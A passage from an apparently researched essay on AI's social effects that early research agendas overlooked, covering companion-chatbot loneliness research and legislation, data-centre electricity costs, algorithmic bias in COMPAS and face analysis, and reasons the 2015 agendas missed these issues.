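The type of chatbot made little difference overall. At first, people who spoke to the chatbot seemed slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed, but this advantage faded among heavy users. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those who had open-ended ones, but also less dependent. The clearest pattern was that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, depended on it more and saw less of other people.

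That pattern is weaker evidence than the size of the study suggests. Fang and her co-authors assigned the voice and the topic at random, but participants decided how long to talk. Lonely people may use chatbots more, or chatbots may make people lonely, or both. The study also had no group without a chatbot. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to assign some people to long daily conversations and others to none, ideally for much longer than four weeks.

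Legislators are already trying to regulate chatbots, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 bills specifically about them in American states this year. A California law in force since January requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be children that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

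### Data centres and electricity

Data centres use about 4 per cent of American electricity and 26 per cent of Virginia's, and Lawfare cites a projection that the national share will reach 7 to 12 per cent by 2028. Neighbours notice large sites because of how much electricity each one uses. A data centre that can draw a gigawatt, and runs at 80 per cent of that on average, uses about 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year, as much as 650,000 American homes.

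The main argument is about who pays for the extra power stations and lines. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, holds auctions that pay power stations to be available when demand peaks. The cost rose from $2.2 billion for the year to May 2025 to $14.7 billion for the following year. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion to existing and expected data centres. That is about $140 for each of the region's 67 million people, though businesses pay part of it.

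But new demand does not always raise bills. A grid has large fixed costs, and a new big customer can share them if there is spare capacity. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that prices had tended to rise less in the states where demand had grown fastest since 2019. Voters who blame data centres for their bills are therefore right only in some places.

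Opposition has been effective locally. The research group Data Center Watch counted 20 projects, worth about $98 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed between April and June 2025, although a delay costs a developer much less than a refusal. State legislators considered 238 bills on data centres that year and passed more than 40, according to MultiState's *Key Takeaways from the 2025 Elections and 2026 State Partisan Control* (2025). More than half of the 238 dealt with energy.

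Congress also has several bills. One would make large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need, and another would create separate electricity rates for them, according to WilmerHale's *Data Centers and the 2026 Midterms* (2026). One of the firm's lawyers expects some places to replace their moratoriums with more tailored rules now that the elections are over.

### Algorithmic bias

Russell and colleagues mention "race, class, and gender" once, as lines along which automation might widen income gaps, but they do not ask whether a program might itself treat people unfairly. In October 2016, Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Ryan Calo objected to this kind of omission in a *Nature* article, *There is a blind spot in AI research*. Calo had commented on a draft of the 2015 agenda.

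Crawford and Calo argued that fear of future superintelligence was distracting people from systems already in use. They thought researchers relied too heavily on obeying existing law, designing good values into products, and thought experiments such as the trolley problem. None of these responses measures how a system affects the people it is used on. They wanted researchers to study those effects in the communities concerned, from the first design to daily use.

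One of their examples was COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In May 2016 ProPublica published an analysis of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23 per cent of white defendants. The program's maker replied that its scores meant the same for both groups. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended.

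Both sides had their figures right. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 30 of 100 in another. A program flags 50 people in the first group and 30 in the second, and is right about 60 per cent of them in each. In the first group it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people who would not have reoffended, or 40 per cent. In the second it wrongly flags 12 of 70, or 17 per cent. Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the three quantities are tied together:

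share wrongly flagged = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

Here *p* is the share of the group that reoffends, *v* is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *t* is the share of reoffenders whom the program flags. If *p* differs between two groups while *v* and *t* are the same, the share wrongly flagged must also differ. A better program can reduce the errors, but someone still has to decide which kind of equality matters more. A lawyer or philosopher could have worked on that question in 2015.

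Other biases are easier to fix. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had three commercial programs guess the sex of 1,270 members of parliament in African and Nordic countries from their photographs. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018:

| Program | Error rate, lighter-skinned men | Error rate, darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
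|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

All three companies had released new versions in the meantime. Few studies of AI's social effects have led to such quick and measurable improvements.

In Washington, "bias" in AI now also means political bias. The Trump administration wants to rid AI of opinions it considers "woke", and both parties say that AI should be impartial but disagree about what that requires, according to JD Supra. WilmerHale expects Congress to ask about models whose answers match foreign governments' propaganda.

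### Why the early lists missed them

The best explanation for most of these omissions is the kind of machine the researchers had in mind. Russell and colleagues wrote that AI research had focused for 20 years on agents, "systems that perceive and act in some environment". Someone who pictures a car or a drone asks what it may do and who is liable when it does harm. They have no reason to ask whose books it learned from, whether a lonely teenager will talk to it all night, or whether its computer will raise the neighbours' electricity bills. The models of 2026 learned from the work of millions of people, and companies offer them to everyone, which led to disputes over copyright, fake images, emotional attachment and electricity.

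Another explanation is that few of the people affected took part. Russell and colleagues thank 18 people for comments, mostly computer scientists, along with some economists and philosophers and one lawyer. None of the 18 is known for representing a trade union, a civil rights organisation or artists. Their absence probably explains the neglect of bias. In February 2014 a coalition of American civil rights groups had published principles for the use of big data, including fairness in automated decisions, and any of these groups could have told the drafters about the problem. Writers might also have raised copyright, since the Authors Guild was suing Google at the time for scanning millions of books.

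Wider participation would have helped less with the other subjects. Crawford and Calo cared a great deal about affected communities, but their article did not cover copyright, fake images or electricity either. Horvitz's list came from a panel of AI researchers, yet it covered several of these subjects better than the 2015 agenda did, because he also considered people's everyday dealings with software, including how relationships with it would develop and how people might come to depend on it.

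Dividing research into near-term and long-term problems may have made these disputes worse. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask how injustices caused by present-day algorithms could make inequality lasting or irreversible. That question does not fit easily into an agenda that discusses current machines and superintelligence under separate headings.

Most of these questions could have been raised in 2015 without foreseeing ChatGPT, which was largely unforeseeable then. COMPAS was already in use. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum was disturbed to find people confiding in ELIZA, a very simple program that turned their statements into questions. Microsoft had launched Xiaoice, a companion chatbot for Chinese users, in 2014. Andreu Perez and colleagues were right that the AI of their day could recognise only basic emotions, but people had confided in ELIZA even though it could recognise none. Horvitz even suggested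 studying people's reactions in advance by having a hidden person play the part of a future machine.

The defence is only a little stronger on copyright. In *Copyright for Literate Robots* (2016), the law professor James Grimmelmann examined how American courts had come to excuse copying when only machines read the copies, and worried about the consequences. ROSS also trained the kind of narrow search tool that people in 2015 could easily imagine.

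Early agendas missed the problem of fake voices through inattention as much as lack of foresight. Andreu Perez and colleagues wrote that WaveNet, a Google DeepMind program, could impersonate any human voice. They listed this among AI's significant applications, but their summary of AI's ethical and legal issues covers privacy, jobs, legal responsibility, civil rights and military misuse.

The defence works best for electricity, because it would be unreasonable to blame computer scientists for missing a surge in demand that energy specialists had not expected either. In 2016 specialists at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres had used about 70 billion kilowatt-hours in 2014 and would use about 73 billion in 2020. The laboratory's figure for 2023 was 176 billion.
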